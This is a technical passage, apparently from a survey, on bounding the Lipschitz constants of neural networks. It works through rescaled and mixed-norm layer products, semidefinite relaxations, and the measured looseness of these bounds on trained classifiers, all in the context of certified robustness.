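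A sharper bound multiplies some of the weight matrices together before taking absolute values, which lets weights of opposite sign cancel. For one hidden layer, it is the average of ‖W2W1‖ and ‖ |W2| |W1| ‖. On the random networks, this bound was on average 0.29 times the layer product, but its number of terms doubles with each added hidden layer.

Their other test shows how rescaling can remove growth with depth. It uses a network that approximates x² for inputs between 0 and 1. Let g be the function that rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of this interval and falls back to 0 on the second half. Applying g to its own output r times gives a zigzag gr, and

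x² ≈ x − g1(x)/4 − g2(x)/16 − … − g6(x)/4^6.

The network has six hidden layers. In each, two neurons compute the next zigzag from g(x) = 1 − ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x), and a third stores the running total.

Pintore and Després report a layer product of 2,049, an absolute-value product of 7 and a true Lipschitz constant of 1.98. They do not name the norm for this test, but it must be ℓ∞, because the row sums give the same layer product. The first matrix has row-sum norm 2, the next five each have 4, and the last has 1 + 2/4^6, so the product is 2 × 4^5 × (1 + 2/4^6) = 2,049.

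In the forward pass, the entries of vi for the two zigzag neurons are 2 in the first layer and quadruple in each later layer, reaching 2,048 in the sixth. But the running total multiplies the r-th zigzag by 1/4^r, so each zigzag adds exactly 1 to the bound. The original x adds another 1, for a total of 7. The row-sum product quadruples with each extra layer because it uses the largest row in every matrix and ignores the small weights through which the zigzag neurons reach the output.

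The absolute-value product is still 3.5 times too large. The two neurons in each pair have slopes of 2 and −2, but their absolute values add to 4. The sharper bound of Pintore and Després lets the slopes cancel and gives the true constant.

Rescaling also cannot correct every poor choice of weights. On the interval, the same g can be written as ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2). This version uses different neurons, so no diagonal rescaling can convert one version into the other. With six hidden layers, the new version has a layer product of about 131,000 and an absolute-value product of about 32. Pintore and Després found that its absolute-value product grows exponentially with depth, whereas that of the first version grows by 1 per layer.

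### The looseness that remains

The function f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) shows the remaining sources of looseness separately. With one input, one output and one hidden layer, the best rescaled product in all three norms is the sum of the absolute path weights, 3 + 2 = 5. The formal constant is 3, which occurs when only the first neuron is on. The true constant is 1, because the two neurons always switch on together.

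The step from 5 to 3 depends on the slope of the activation. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) makes the general point that the layer product holds for any activation with Lipschitz constant 1, so the bound does not use the fact that the slopes of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are never negative. If one neuron could have slope 1 and the other slope −1, f could have a slope of 5.

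The step from 3 to 1 depends on which neurons can be on together, and biases can change this without affecting any of the bounds. Kuang and colleagues construct a network that alternately adds and subtracts ReLU(x + bᵢ) over an even number d of neurons. If all the biases are equal, the terms cancel and the true constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, only the terms of one sign are on in some interval, and the constant is d/2. In both cases the layer product is d in all three norms, and no rescaling can lower it.

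## Using different norms for different layers

Rescaling the hidden neurons before taking row sums has the same effect as measuring each hidden vector in a weighted ℓ∞ norm, with a separate weight for each neuron. A layer product can also use different types of norm for different layers, such as ℓ1 for one, ℓ2 for the next and ℓ∞ for a third. For some networks, this gives a tighter bound than any rescaling, but three of the operator norms it may require are NP-hard to compute.

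Take a network with three weight matrices. Let p be the norm on its inputs, r and s the norms on its two hidden layers, and q the norm on its outputs. Then

L(f) ≤ ‖W3‖s→q · ‖W2‖r→s · ‖W1‖p→r,

and longer networks work the same way. *What Is a Matrix Norm?* (2021) proves the step for two matrices A and B by splitting ‖ABx‖ / ‖x‖ into ‖ABx‖ / ‖Bx‖ times ‖Bx‖ / ‖x‖, where any norm can measure Bx. As before, a ReLU between the matrices adds no factor.

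The certificate determines only the first norm, p, and the last, q. The threat model sets p, and q sets the factor by which a change in the scores can shrink the margin. If the network has one output, such as the gap between two scores, q makes no difference, because every ℓp norm of a single number is its absolute value. Any choice of hidden norms gives a valid bound, so the smallest of the resulting products is valid too, though it can't be smaller than the formal constant.

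### The nine norms

Choosing ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ separately for the input and the output gives nine operator norms for a matrix. *A top nine list* (Lewis, 2023) proves a formula for each. The table also gives their values for the matrix [[2, −1, 3], [0, 4, 1]] from the section on computing norms.

| | Output ℓ1 | Output ℓ2 | Output ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input ℓ1 | Largest column ℓ1 norm: 5 | Largest column ℓ2 norm: 4.12 | Largest absolute entry: 4 |
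| Input ℓ2 | NP-hard: 5.74 | Spectral norm: 4.16 | Largest row ℓ2 norm: 4.12 |
| Input ℓ∞ | NP-hard: 9 | NP-hard: 6.71 | Largest row ℓ1 norm: 6 |

The values grow from top to bottom because the input ball grows, and from right to left because the output norm grows.

The corners of the input ball explain which entries are easy to compute. The length of Wa is a convex function of a, so its maximum over the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ ball occurs at a corner. The ℓ1 ball in n dimensions has only 2n corners, each with a single nonzero coordinate of 1 or −1, and W maps them to its columns and their negatives. The 1→q norm is therefore the largest ℓq norm of any column of W, for any q.

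The ℓ∞ ball has 2^n corners, one for each vector of signs. If the output norm is also ℓ∞, only the largest output entry matters, and the best signs for each row are easy to find. With an ℓ1 or ℓ2 output norm, all the output entries count, and the best signs for one row may not be the best for another. In the example, (1, −1, 1) gives (6, −3) and (1, 1, 1) gives (4, 5). The first output has the larger ℓ2 norm, but both have the same ℓ1 norm.

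The remaining entries follow from a general form of the transpose rule. If p* and q* are the dual exponents of p and q, the p→q norm of W equals the q*→p* norm of Wᵀ. The column formula for the 1→q norm therefore gives a row formula for the p→∞ norm, which is the largest ℓp* norm of any row. The 2→1 norm of W equals the ∞→2 norm of Wᵀ, so it is just as hard to compute.

*Estimating the matrix p → q norm* recounts that Rohn proved computing the ∞→1 norm is NP-hard and that Steinberg extended this result to every p→q norm with q < p. As in the hardness proof described earlier, finding the best sign vector can amount to solving a hard graph problem. Hendrickx and Olshevsky showed that for ∞→q norms with rational q, even approximating the norm to within some fixed relative error is NP-hard.

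The problem is hard for large matrices in general, but some cases are easy. The network traffic classifier mentioned earlier had 14 input features. Reversing all the signs in a vector doesn't change the norm, so a program would have to try only 2^13 = 8,192 sign vectors for its first layer. For an MNIST classifier with 784 inputs, that number exceeds 10^235.

The norm is also easy to compute for matrices without negative entries, as *Approximating q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (2025) explains. For an ℓ∞ input, the corner that gives the largest output norm is the vector of ones. The norm is just as easy to compute if flipping the signs of some rows and columns removes all the negative entries. Truong and Duong (2026), in *On the Induced Norms of Matrices and Grothendieck problems*, derive exact values for several other special matrices, including diagonal and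 rank-one matrices.

### What the easy norms allow

None of the six easy norms has a smaller exponent on the output than on the input, so a product that uses only these norms can move from ℓ1 to ℓ2 or ℓ∞, and from ℓ2 to ℓ∞, but not in the other direction.

For an ℓ∞ threat model, this leaves only row sums in every layer. For ℓ2, the product can use spectral norms before some layer, the largest row ℓ2 norm at that layer, and row sums after it. An ℓ1 threat model allows the most choices, with K(K + 1)/2 sequences of norms for K layers and one output. A program can find the smallest product without trying them all by storing the smallest product so far that ends in each of the three norms and updating these three numbers one layer at a time.

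An ℓ2 product also bounds the ℓ1 constant, but for an ℓ1 threat the first layer's spectral norm can be replaced with its 1→2 norm, which is the largest ℓ2 norm of its columns. The 1→2 norm is never larger than the spectral norm, and for a matrix with d columns it can be smaller by a factor of up to √d. It can also be computed without iteration.

In the large random network described earlier, with 100 inputs and 10,000 neurons per layer, the first matrix has a spectral norm of about 1.56 and columns about 1.41 long, so the gain is only 10%. The gain is larger when the first layer is narrower. With as many neurons as inputs, the column lengths of a large random matrix are about half its spectral norm.

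The same substitution works for convolutions. At stride 1, the 1→2 norm is the square root of the largest sum, over input channels, of the squared entries of all the filters that read from that channel. In the one-dimensional layer worked through earlier, input channel 1 has the filters (1, −2, 1) and (1, 1, 1), which give √9 = 3. Replacing the layer's spectral norm of 4.19 with 3 lowers the bound for an ℓ1 threat by 28%.

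At the last layer, a bound on a single score needs only the ℓ2 norm of that score's row, which can be up to √m times smaller than the spectral norm of a last matrix with m rows. For a classifier's margin, however, replacing the last spectral norm with the largest row norm may not help, because the output norm is then ℓ∞ and the margin factor rises from √2 to 2. For the final matrix [[2, 1], [2, −1]] used earlier, the largest row norm gives 2 × √5 ≈ 4.47, compared with 4 from the spectral norm and 2 from the norm of the row difference.

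### Example A revisited

Example A shows how much looser an ℓ∞ certificate is when it avoids the hard norms. Its matrices are W1 = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] and W2 = [1, 1], and its true constant is 2. Because W1 has two inputs, computing its hard norms requires checking only two sign vectors. W1 maps (1, 1) to (2, 0) and (1, −1) to (0, 2), and both outputs have length 2 in every ℓp norm.

| Hidden norm | Norm of W1 | Norm of W2 | Product |
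|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ2 | 2 | √2 | 2√2 ≈ 2.83 |
| ℓ1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

W1 has the same norm under all three choices, but each choice allows a different set of hidden vectors. Limiting the ℓ∞ norm to 2 allows the vector (2, 2), which is unreachable, while limiting the ℓ1 norm to 2 excludes it. With the ℓ1 limit, the product becomes exact, which no rescaling could achieve.

An ℓ1 hidden norm is not always the best choice. In Example B, where the network copies one input to n neurons and uses only the first, the product is n with a hidden ℓ1 norm and 1 with a hidden ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ1 norm suits hidden layers in which only a few neurons can change a lot at once, while the ℓ∞ norm suits those in which many can but the next layer uses only a few of them.

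### Upper bounds for the hard norms

Larger networks need an upper bound in place of a hard norm. The simplest one for ∞→2 is

‖W‖∞→2 ≤ √d · ‖W‖2,

where d is the number of inputs to the layer. The earlier conversion of an ℓ2 product to an ℓ∞ bound is therefore a mixed-norm bound with this estimate in the first layer. Any better estimate of the first layer's ∞→2 norm improves the certificate and leaves the other layers alone.

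Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, give this bound and another, the sum of the ℓ2 norms of the columns. They study classifiers that first reduce an image to a few features with a linear map W. If the rest of the classifier has ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L, the whole classifier has a constant of at most L · ‖W‖∞→2 for ℓ∞ inputs. They argue that setting many entries of W to zero shrinks the column norms, which tightens the bound.

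A third bound is the Euclidean length of the vector of absolute row sums. It holds because the size of output entry i can't exceed the absolute sum of row i. This bound is always at least as good as the sum of column norms, because the vector of absolute row sums is the sum of the columns after each entry is replaced by its absolute value, and the triangle inequality makes its length at most the sum of the column lengths. The bound is exact for nonnegative matrices.

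| Bound on the ∞→2 norm | [[2, −1, 3], [0, 4, 1]] | Diagonal matrix with entries 10, 1, …, 1 (d = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| √d times the spectral norm | 7.20 | 100 |
| Sum of column ℓ2 norms | 9.29 | 109 |
| Length of the vector of row sums | 7.81 | 14.1 |
| Exact value | 6.71 | 14.1 |

√d · ‖W‖2 fails for the diagonal matrix because the matrix's spectral norm comes from a single input, while the factor √d is right only when all 100 inputs contribute equally.

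For the first layer of the large random network, in contrast, √d · ‖W‖2 is very close to the exact ∞→2 norm. The average squared length of Wu over all sign vectors u equals the sum of the squared entries of W, so the ∞→2 norm is at least the Frobenius norm. The Frobenius norm of this layer is about 14.1, and √d times the spectral norm is 15.6. Computing the ∞→2 norm exactly would therefore improve the converted ℓ∞ bound by at most about 10%.

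Semidefinite programming gives bounds with a guaranteed accuracy. The square of the ∞→2 norm is the largest value of

the sum over all i and j of (WᵀW)ij · ti · tj,

where each ti is 1 or −1. The relaxation replaces each sign ti with a unit vector and each product ti · tj with a dot product. Signs are unit vectors in one dimension, so the new maximum can't be smaller than the old one. The dot products form a matrix with ones on its diagonal and no negative eigenvalues, and a solver can maximise over such matrices efficiently. For the 2 × 3 matrix, the result is exactly 6.71.

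The relaxation for ∞→2 overestimates the norm by at most a factor of √(π/2), or about 1.25. Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) proved in *Inapproximability of Matrix p → q Norms* that guaranteeing any smaller factor is NP-hard, for both ∞→2 and 2→1.

For the ∞→1 norm, the same idea uses one set of signs for the inputs and another for the outputs. The largest possible ratio between the relaxation and the norm is Grothendieck's constant, whose exact value is unknown. Bhattiprolu and colleagues put it between about 1.676 and 1.782. They also cite a proof that approximating the norm to within a factor below π/2 (about 1.57) is NP-hard.

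In Example A, the relaxation gives 2 for the ∞→2 norm of W1, which is exact, but 2√2 for its ∞→1 norm. Multiplying by the corresponding norm of W2 gives 2.83 with either hidden norm. This is below the row-sum product of 4, but the bound with a hidden ℓ1 norm is no longer exact.

### How GeoLIP uses the ∞→1 norm

Wang and colleagues apply these relaxations to both layers of a two-layer network at once, in a program called GeoLIP. This gives a joint bound, which serves here as a reference for judging layer products.

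For a network with one hidden layer and one output, let A be the matrix with one column per hidden neuron, equal to that neuron's incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weight. For a given on/off pattern, the gradient is the sum of the columns whose neurons are on. This sum is Ay, where y has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The formal constant for ℓ∞ inputs is then the largest ℓ1 norm of Ay over all such y.

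This would be the ∞→1 norm of A if the entries of y were 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. GeoLIP closes the difference as follows:

1. Write each entry of y as (ti + 1)/2, where ti is 1 or −1. Then Ay = (At + a)/2, where a is the sum of all the columns of A.
2. Replace a with τa, where τ is one more sign. The maximum stays the same, because reversing τ and all the ti together only reverses the sign of the vector.
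3. Attach a to A as an extra column. The formal constant is now exactly half the ∞→1 norm of the enlarged matrix.
4. Replace all the signs with unit vectors and solve the semidefinite program.

The answer is between the formal constant and Grothendieck's constant times the formal constant. For ℓ2 inputs, the formal constant is half the ∞→2 norm of the same enlarged matrix, so the factor in the upper bound is √(π/2) instead of Grothendieck's constant.

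In Example A, the enlarged matrix is [[1, 1, 2], [1, −1, 0]]. Its ∞→1 norm is 4, and the formal constant is half of that, 2. The semidefinite program gives 1 + √2, about 2.41, reached when the unit vectors for the two neurons lie 45 degrees on either side of the one for τ. GeoLIP's bound is therefore 21% too high, compared with 41% for the relaxed mixed-norm products and 100% for the row sums.

Wang and colleagues warn that two-layer formal constants may be much harder to approximate for ℓp threats with p below 2, because they correspond to ∞→q norms with q above 2. The ℓ1 threat is an exception because it corresponds to the ∞→∞ norm, which is easy to compute without relaxation. The formal constant is then the largest absolute value obtained by summing the positive entries and the negative entries of each row of A separately.

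In deeper networks, the on/off variables of different layers multiply each other, so the formal constant is no longer a matrix norm. GeoLIP then uses changes in the neurons' inputs and outputs instead of on/off patterns. The change in a neuron's output always lies between zero and the change in its input, and each network input changes by at most 1. A semidefinite program combines these limits into one bound. It differs from LipSDP only in the limit on the network inputs. The guaranteed factors apply only to two-layer networks.

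### Networks designed around mixed norms

Some researchers choose the norms before the weights, then restrict the weights so that every factor in the product is at most 1. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) limit the p→∞ norm of the first matrix and the row-sum norm of every later matrix to at most 1. For Euclidean inputs, this means that each row of the first matrix has ℓ2 norm at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of the later matrices sum to at most 1. All of these norms are easy to compute.

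"Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation" replaces ReLU with GroupSort, an activation that sorts the values within small groups of neurons. For example, the absolute value function has Lipschitz constant 1, but writing it with ReLU as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) gives an ℓ∞ product of 2. GroupSort turns the pair (x, −x) into (|x|, −|x|), and the output row [1, 0] selects the first entry, so the product is 1. Sorting never increases distances in any ℓp norm.

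Anil and colleagues proved that these networks can approximate any function with ℓp Lipschitz constant 1 on a closed and bounded set as closely as desired. The main step combines two networks f and g into one that computes the larger of their outputs. It stacks their first matrices, runs the later layers side by side, and sorts the two results. Stacking doesn't raise the largest row norm, but it can raise the spectral norm. For example, stacking [1] on [1] gives a matrix with spectral norm √2. The proof therefore fails if every layer has a spectral norm limit, and Anil and colleagues left open whether the result still holds.

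Later theoretical work uses the same combination. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) assumes Euclidean inputs and works with the 2→∞ norm. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026), which solves differential equations with such networks, also needs a Euclidean bound on an output with several entries. If each of m outputs has constant K, the Euclidean constant of the whole output can be as large as √m · K, where the factor √m comes from converting from ℓ∞ back to ℓ2. *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* (2026) proves that limiting the matrix norm of every layer need not slow the rate at which approximations of smooth functions improve as networks grow.

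These theorems concern what a network can represent when its weights obey the limits, so they don't imply that the same product is tight for a network trained without limits. In a wide random network, using a 2→∞ norm in the first layer would still leave every later layer with row sums that grow with width.

Transformers use mixed norms for a different reason, which is that their inputs are words. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the norm of every weight matrix while training language models. A language model represents each token, a word or part of one, as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the embedding matrix by this vector selects one of the matrix's columns. The token vectors are corners of the ℓ1 ball, so the natural norm for the embedding matrix uses ℓ1 on the input and equals the largest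 column norm. Newhouse and colleagues kept every column's root-mean-square (RMS) norm, its ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of its number of entries, at or below 1.

The other matrices have the RMS norm on both their inputs and outputs. The resulting operator norm is the spectral norm times √(number of inputs / number of outputs). In a plain chain of layers, these factors cancel except for the first input size and the last output size, so the RMS norm rescales the ℓ2 product without making the bound tighter.

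The choice of norm across tokens matters more. They measure a sequence by the largest RMS norm of any token's vector, which amounts to ℓ2 within a token and ℓ∞ between tokens. For fixed attention weights, attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the vectors in the sequence. The weights in each average are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the attention matrix has row-sum norm 1 and averaging adds no factor to the bound. With ℓ2 between tokens, averaging can add a factor of √n. This happens when all n tokens attend only to the first, because the attention matrix then has a column of ones and its spectral norm is √n, as in Example B.

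The remaining effect is that of changes in the attention weights, which is unbounded in ordinary self-attention. Newhouse and colleagues get a finite bound by removing layer normalisation, changing how attention scales its dot products, and using the weight limits to bound every activation, starting from the capped embeddings. A 145-million-parameter model with a bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly. Matching an unrestricted baseline's 39.4% required looser weight limits, which raised the bound to 10^264. That model's largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, which suggests that the network operates far from the worst case the bound allows.

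## Measured looseness on trained networks

Researchers measure how loose a product bound is on a trained network by dividing it by a reference value. The exact Lipschitz constant would be the ideal reference, but it is feasible to compute only for very small networks. For larger networks, they can divide by a tighter upper bound, which underestimates the looseness, or by the largest gradient norm among many sampled inputs, which overestimates it. The true ratio lies between these two results.

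The measurements below come from small networks, mostly MNIST classifiers. Only two of the source papers cover both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and none gives products in all three norms for the same network.

### The networks and their ratios

Wang and colleagues trained ReLU networks on MNIST for ten epochs, to more than 92% accuracy, and measured the score for the digit 8. Five of the networks have one hidden layer, with 8 to 256 neurons. For the two smallest, they computed the formal constant exactly by trying every on/off pattern of the neurons. The largest of 200,000 sampled gradients came within 0.05% of it. The true constant lies between these two values, so almost none of the looseness on these two networks comes from patterns that no input can produce.

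In *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024) trained 13 MNIST classifiers with 1 to 17 hidden layers. They used ℓ2 adversarial training (training on images altered to cause mistakes) and reached more than 96% accuracy. The activation is MaxMin, the version of GroupSort that sorts neurons in pairs. When MaxMin is rewritten with ReLUs, LipSDP gives the activation alone a constant of √2 instead of 1. Pauli and colleagues got tighter upper bounds by using the facts that sorting preserves the sum of each pair and never increases distances. Their ℓ2 figures cover all ten scores, while their ℓ∞ figures cover only the score for the digit 8.

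Latorre and colleagues trained an MNIST network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, set the smallest 95% of the weights to zero, and retrained the rest with no loss of accuracy. For the digit 8, the ℓ∞ product is 691.5, their best upper bound is 88.3, and the steepest of 50,000 sampled gradients gives 84.2. The product is therefore about 8 times the true Lipschitz constant.

Jordan and Dimakis computed exact Lipschitz constants over small regions of input space, and Pintore and Després compared layer-product bounds for convolutional networks with their own sharper upper bound.

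In the table, "7 × 64" means seven hidden layers of 64 neurons each. Where a cell gives a range, the low end is the ratio to an upper bound and the high end is the ratio to a sampled lower bound.

| Source | Network | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ReLU, 1 × 8 | 1.7 | 3.1 | – | Exact |
| Wang and colleagues | ReLU, 1 × 16 | 1.6 | 3.3 | – | Exact |
| Wang and colleagues | ReLU, 1 × 64 | 1.8–1.9 | 4.2–4.8 | – | Upper – sampled |
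| Wang and colleagues | ReLU, 1 × 256 | 1.9–2.4 | 6.3–8.8 | – | Upper – sampled |
| Wang and colleagues | ReLU, 2 × 64 | – | 17–29 | – | Upper – sampled |
| Wang and colleagues | ReLU, 7 × 64 | – | 9,900–73,000 | – | Upper – sampled |
| Pauli and colleagues | MaxMin, 1 × 128 | 1.1–1.4 | 4.6–7.3 | – | Upper – sampled |
| Pauli and colleagues | MaxMin, 4 × 32 | 1.3–2.8 | 176–560 | – | Upper – sampled |
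| Pauli and colleagues | MaxMin, 7 × 128 | 1.6–4.5 | 33,000–134,000 | – | Upper – sampled |
| Pauli and colleagues | MaxMin, 17 × 128 | 3.1–138 | 1.4 × 10^11 – 4.1 × 10^13 | – | Upper – sampled |
| Latorre and colleagues | 300 and 100, 95% pruned | – | 7.8–8.2 | – | Upper – sampled |
| Jordan and Dimakis | ReLU, 3 × 20, small regions | – | 3.1* | 10.6* | Exact |
| Jordan and Dimakis | ReLU, three hidden layers, synthetic data | – | 11.0* | – | Exact |
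| Pintore and Després | Convolutional, no weight decay | – | 16.7 | 11.1 | Upper |
| Pintore and Després | Convolutional, strong weight decay | – | 8.9 | 6.3 | Upper |

In the starred ratios, the bound for the other norm is a product of spectral norms, multiplied by √d for ℓ∞, so these ratios do not measure row or column sums.

### ℓ2 against ℓ∞

Wang et al. and Pauli et al. together report both norms for 18 network configurations. In each, the lowest possible ℓ∞ ratio is higher than the highest possible ℓ2 ratio. The gap is modest for networks with one hidden layer and very large for those with many. The ℓ2 ratios are consistent with the result for the MNIST classifier on which Kuang et al. tested rescaling, where the ℓ2 product was 1.5 times an upper bound.

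An ℓ∞ certificate can use either the row-sum product or the ℓ2 product multiplied by √784 = 28. The converted ℓ2 product is smaller on all the ReLU networks with one hidden layer. With 8 neurons it is 309, against 412 for the row-sum product, and with 256 neurons it is 1,000 against 2,697. The comparison assumes that Wang and colleagues used the same trained weights for both norms, which they imply but do not state.

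The conversion loosens the bound only slightly here because the gradients are spread over many pixels. With 8 neurons, the exact ℓ∞ constant is 134.8 and the exact ℓ2 constant is 6.53, a ratio of 20.6, where the maximum is 28. For a vector of 784 independent normal numbers, the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm would be about 22. Multiplying the exact ℓ2 constant by 28 therefore overestimates the ℓ∞ constant by only 36%. The converted product is 2.3 times too large, compared with 3.1 for the row sums.

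The row-sum product is smaller than the converted ℓ2 product on the two smallest MaxMin networks, at 543 versus 657 with 16 neurons and 1,140 versus 1,189 with 32. The comparison slightly favours row sums, because the ℓ2 product has to cover all ten scores. With 64 neurons or more, or with more than one hidden layer, the converted ℓ2 product is smaller. For the 17 × 128 network, the converted ℓ2 product is 2.1 million and the row-sum product is 2.8 × 10^16.

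The activation also affects the ratio. With one hidden layer of 128 neurons, the ℓ2 product is 2.0 to 2.4 times too large for ReLU but only 1.1 to 1.4 times for MaxMin. One likely reason is that MaxMin only reorders the entries of the hidden vector, which preserves its length, whereas ReLU sets some entries to zero and the product does not account for the resulting reduction in length. The two sets of networks were also trained differently, so the activation may not explain the whole difference.

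### Do the random-weight predictions survive training?

For random weights, each extra hidden layer of N neurons multiplies the advantage of the spectral norm over row sums by about 0.4√N. Pauli and colleagues trained networks of three widths at both 7 and 17 hidden layers, so their results can be used to test this on trained weights. At width 64, the ten extra layers multiplied the ℓ2 product by 68 and the ℓ∞ product by 8.2 million, or about 1.5 and 4.9 per layer.

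| Width | Predicted gain in advantage per layer | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 128 | 4.5 | 4.1 |

The agreement is partly luck. The prediction uses average row sums, while the row-sum product uses the largest, and the spectral-norm product grew by a factor of 1.5 per layer instead of the 2.83 at initialisation. But the effect behind the prediction is still clearly present after training: row sums miss most of the cancellation between weights.

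Width affects the ℓ∞ bound less than the random model predicts. With seven hidden layers, going from 32 to 256 neurons should multiply the ℓ∞ product by about 8^3.5, or 1,400, but the measured increase was 56-fold. With one hidden layer, the ℓ∞ ratio should grow roughly as √N, or 5.7-fold from 8 to 256 neurons, but on the ReLU networks it grew 2.1- to 2.9-fold. As predicted, the ℓ2 ratio does not grow with width in the deeper networks. Measured against sampled gradients, it fell from 6.9 at width 32 to 4.5 at width 256.

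The true constant grew with depth much more than predicted. Going from 1 to 17 hidden layers should about double it in random ReLU networks. In the MaxMin networks of width 128, the true ℓ2 constant is at most 70.9 with one hidden layer and at least 536 with 17, so it grew at least 7.6-fold. Jordan and Dimakis also found that exact constants rose much faster with depth than with width on a synthetic problem with two inputs.

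The true constant grows, but the products grow faster, so the looseness ratio still rises. For the 17 × 128 network, the upper bound on the ℓ2 constant is 45 times the sampled lower bound, so the ℓ2 product could be anywhere from 3 to more than 100 times too large. This uncertainty does not affect the comparison with ℓ∞, where the product is at least 140 billion times too large.

### Pruning and the factor √d

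Pruning reduces the absolute sums of rows much more than their Euclidean lengths. If the weights in a row follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the largest 5% in absolute value contribute about 15% of the absolute sum and 28% of the sum of squares. Keeping only these weights cuts the row's absolute sum to about 15% of its original value and its Euclidean length to about 53%. These figures are a rough guide because retraining changes the remaining weights.

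Pruning also leaves fewer terms to cancel. If 5% of the weights remain, a neuron with 300 incoming weights keeps 15 on average, so with random signs the absolute sum is about 4 times the typical signed sum instead of 17 times. This may be why the pruned network has an ℓ∞ ratio of only 8, while the unpruned ReLU network with two hidden layers of 64 has a ratio between 17 and 29 despite its narrower layers. Latorre and colleagues give no figures for their network before pruning, and the two experiments differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pruning.

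They did not report the LipSDP bound times 28 for this network, because they considered the input dimension too large for it to compete. Their other numbers help explain why:

- A semidefinite bound computed directly in ℓ∞ gave 98.8. To match it after conversion, an ℓ2 bound would have to be 3.5 or lower.
- The sampled value of 84.2 implies that the true ℓ2 constant is at least 84.2 / 28 = 3.0. It can be that low only if some gradient has 784 entries of equal size.
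- If the gradients were spread like random normal vectors, the true ℓ2 constant would convert to about 105, so even an exact ℓ2 method would lose to 98.8.

Pruning probably makes the conversion looser, since each first-layer neuron keeps only about 39 of its 784 inputs and the gradient may concentrate on fewer pixels. But the row-sum product is much easier to beat than the direct bound. Any ℓ2 bound below 24.7 would convert to less than 691.5.

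On the MaxMin networks, the converted ℓ2 semidefinite bound was 1.7 to 3.5 times the semidefinite bound computed directly in ℓ∞. It was still smaller than the row-sum product on every network except the one with 16 neurons. Converting from ℓ2 is therefore a poor substitute for a good ℓ∞ method, but it is usually a large improvement on multiplying row sums.

### Exact constants over small regions

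A layer product bounds the Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. A certificate for one image needs a Lipschitz constant only for the region around that image, and this local constant can be much smaller than the global one. The ratio of a global product to a local constant therefore includes looseness unrelated to the choice of norm.

Jordan and Dimakis computed local constants exactly with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each hidden neuron gets a variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and linear inequalities connect this variable to the neuron's input. The gradient calculation multiplies these variables by other numbers. If those numbers have known bounds, four linear inequalities can express each multiplication. A solver then finds which input in the region has the largest gradient norm.

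For networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7, the product of the spectral norms, multiplied by 28, gave a bound that was on average 3.1 times the exact Lipschitz constant over ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1. Each exact computation took about 69 seconds, even with only 60 hidden neurons. For networks trained for 500 epochs on ten-dimensional synthetic data, the bound was 11.0 times the exact constant over the whole unit cube.

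Region size strongly affects the methods that can use it. FastLip propagates intervals through the network to find neurons that stay on or off throughout a region, and uses this to bound the gradient. Its bound was 1.6 times too large on the small MNIST balls, where the intervals are narrow, and 4.9 times too large on the unit cube. It took about 2 milliseconds or less in both cases.

For ℓ1, the spectral product was 10.6 times the exact constant over ℓ1 balls of radius 0.1. The ratio fell to 9.9 at radius 0.2, since a larger ball can contain steeper gradients, which raise the exact constant. These ratios apparently leave out the factor of 28, which ℓ1 does not need. However, Jordan and Dimakis multiplied their LipSDP bound by 28 for ℓ1, which raised its ratio from about 5.8 to 162. Wang and colleagues note that later work found the version of LipSDP they used unreliable as an upper bound,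 so the 5.8 is only an estimate.

An ℓ2 bound can be loose for ℓ1 even if it is nearly exact for ℓ2, because the Euclidean length of a gradient spread over many pixels is much larger than its largest entry. The theorem on random networks gives the ℓ1 and ℓ2 constants the same growth rate, but only for very wide networks and for constants taken over all inputs. The networks here have 60 hidden neurons, and their constants are taken over a small region.

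In the same experiments, the largest gradient norm from 1,000 random samples was on average 42% below the exact ℓ∞ constant on the MNIST networks. Using it in place of the exact constant would inflate a looseness ratio by a factor of about 1.7. Wang and colleagues took 200,000 samples and had almost no error on their two smallest networks, but the error on their deep networks is unknown.

The constant also depends on the choice of output. Several of the ratios in the table are for the score for the digit 8, but a certificate depends on differences between scores, so a ratio for one score may be a poor guide to the certificate's looseness. On a synthetic problem with 100 classes, Jordan and Dimakis report an average local ℓ∞ constant of 72 when they take the smallest value over the competing classes, and 350 for a single constant that covers all of them.

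### Convolutions, pooling and weight decay

Pintore and Després trained three convolutional networks on MNIST, each with two convolutional and two dense layers, at three levels of weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. They report ℓ1 and ℓ∞ layer products but no exact or sampled Lipschitz constants. They compare the products with the sharper bound described earlier, which lets some weights of opposite sign cancel. Across the nine trained networks, the layer product was 4.2 to 11.1 times this bound in ℓ1 and 5.0 to 16.7 times in ℓ∞. It was also 1.9 to 4.4 times the absolute-value product, so unequal scales account for part of the gap.

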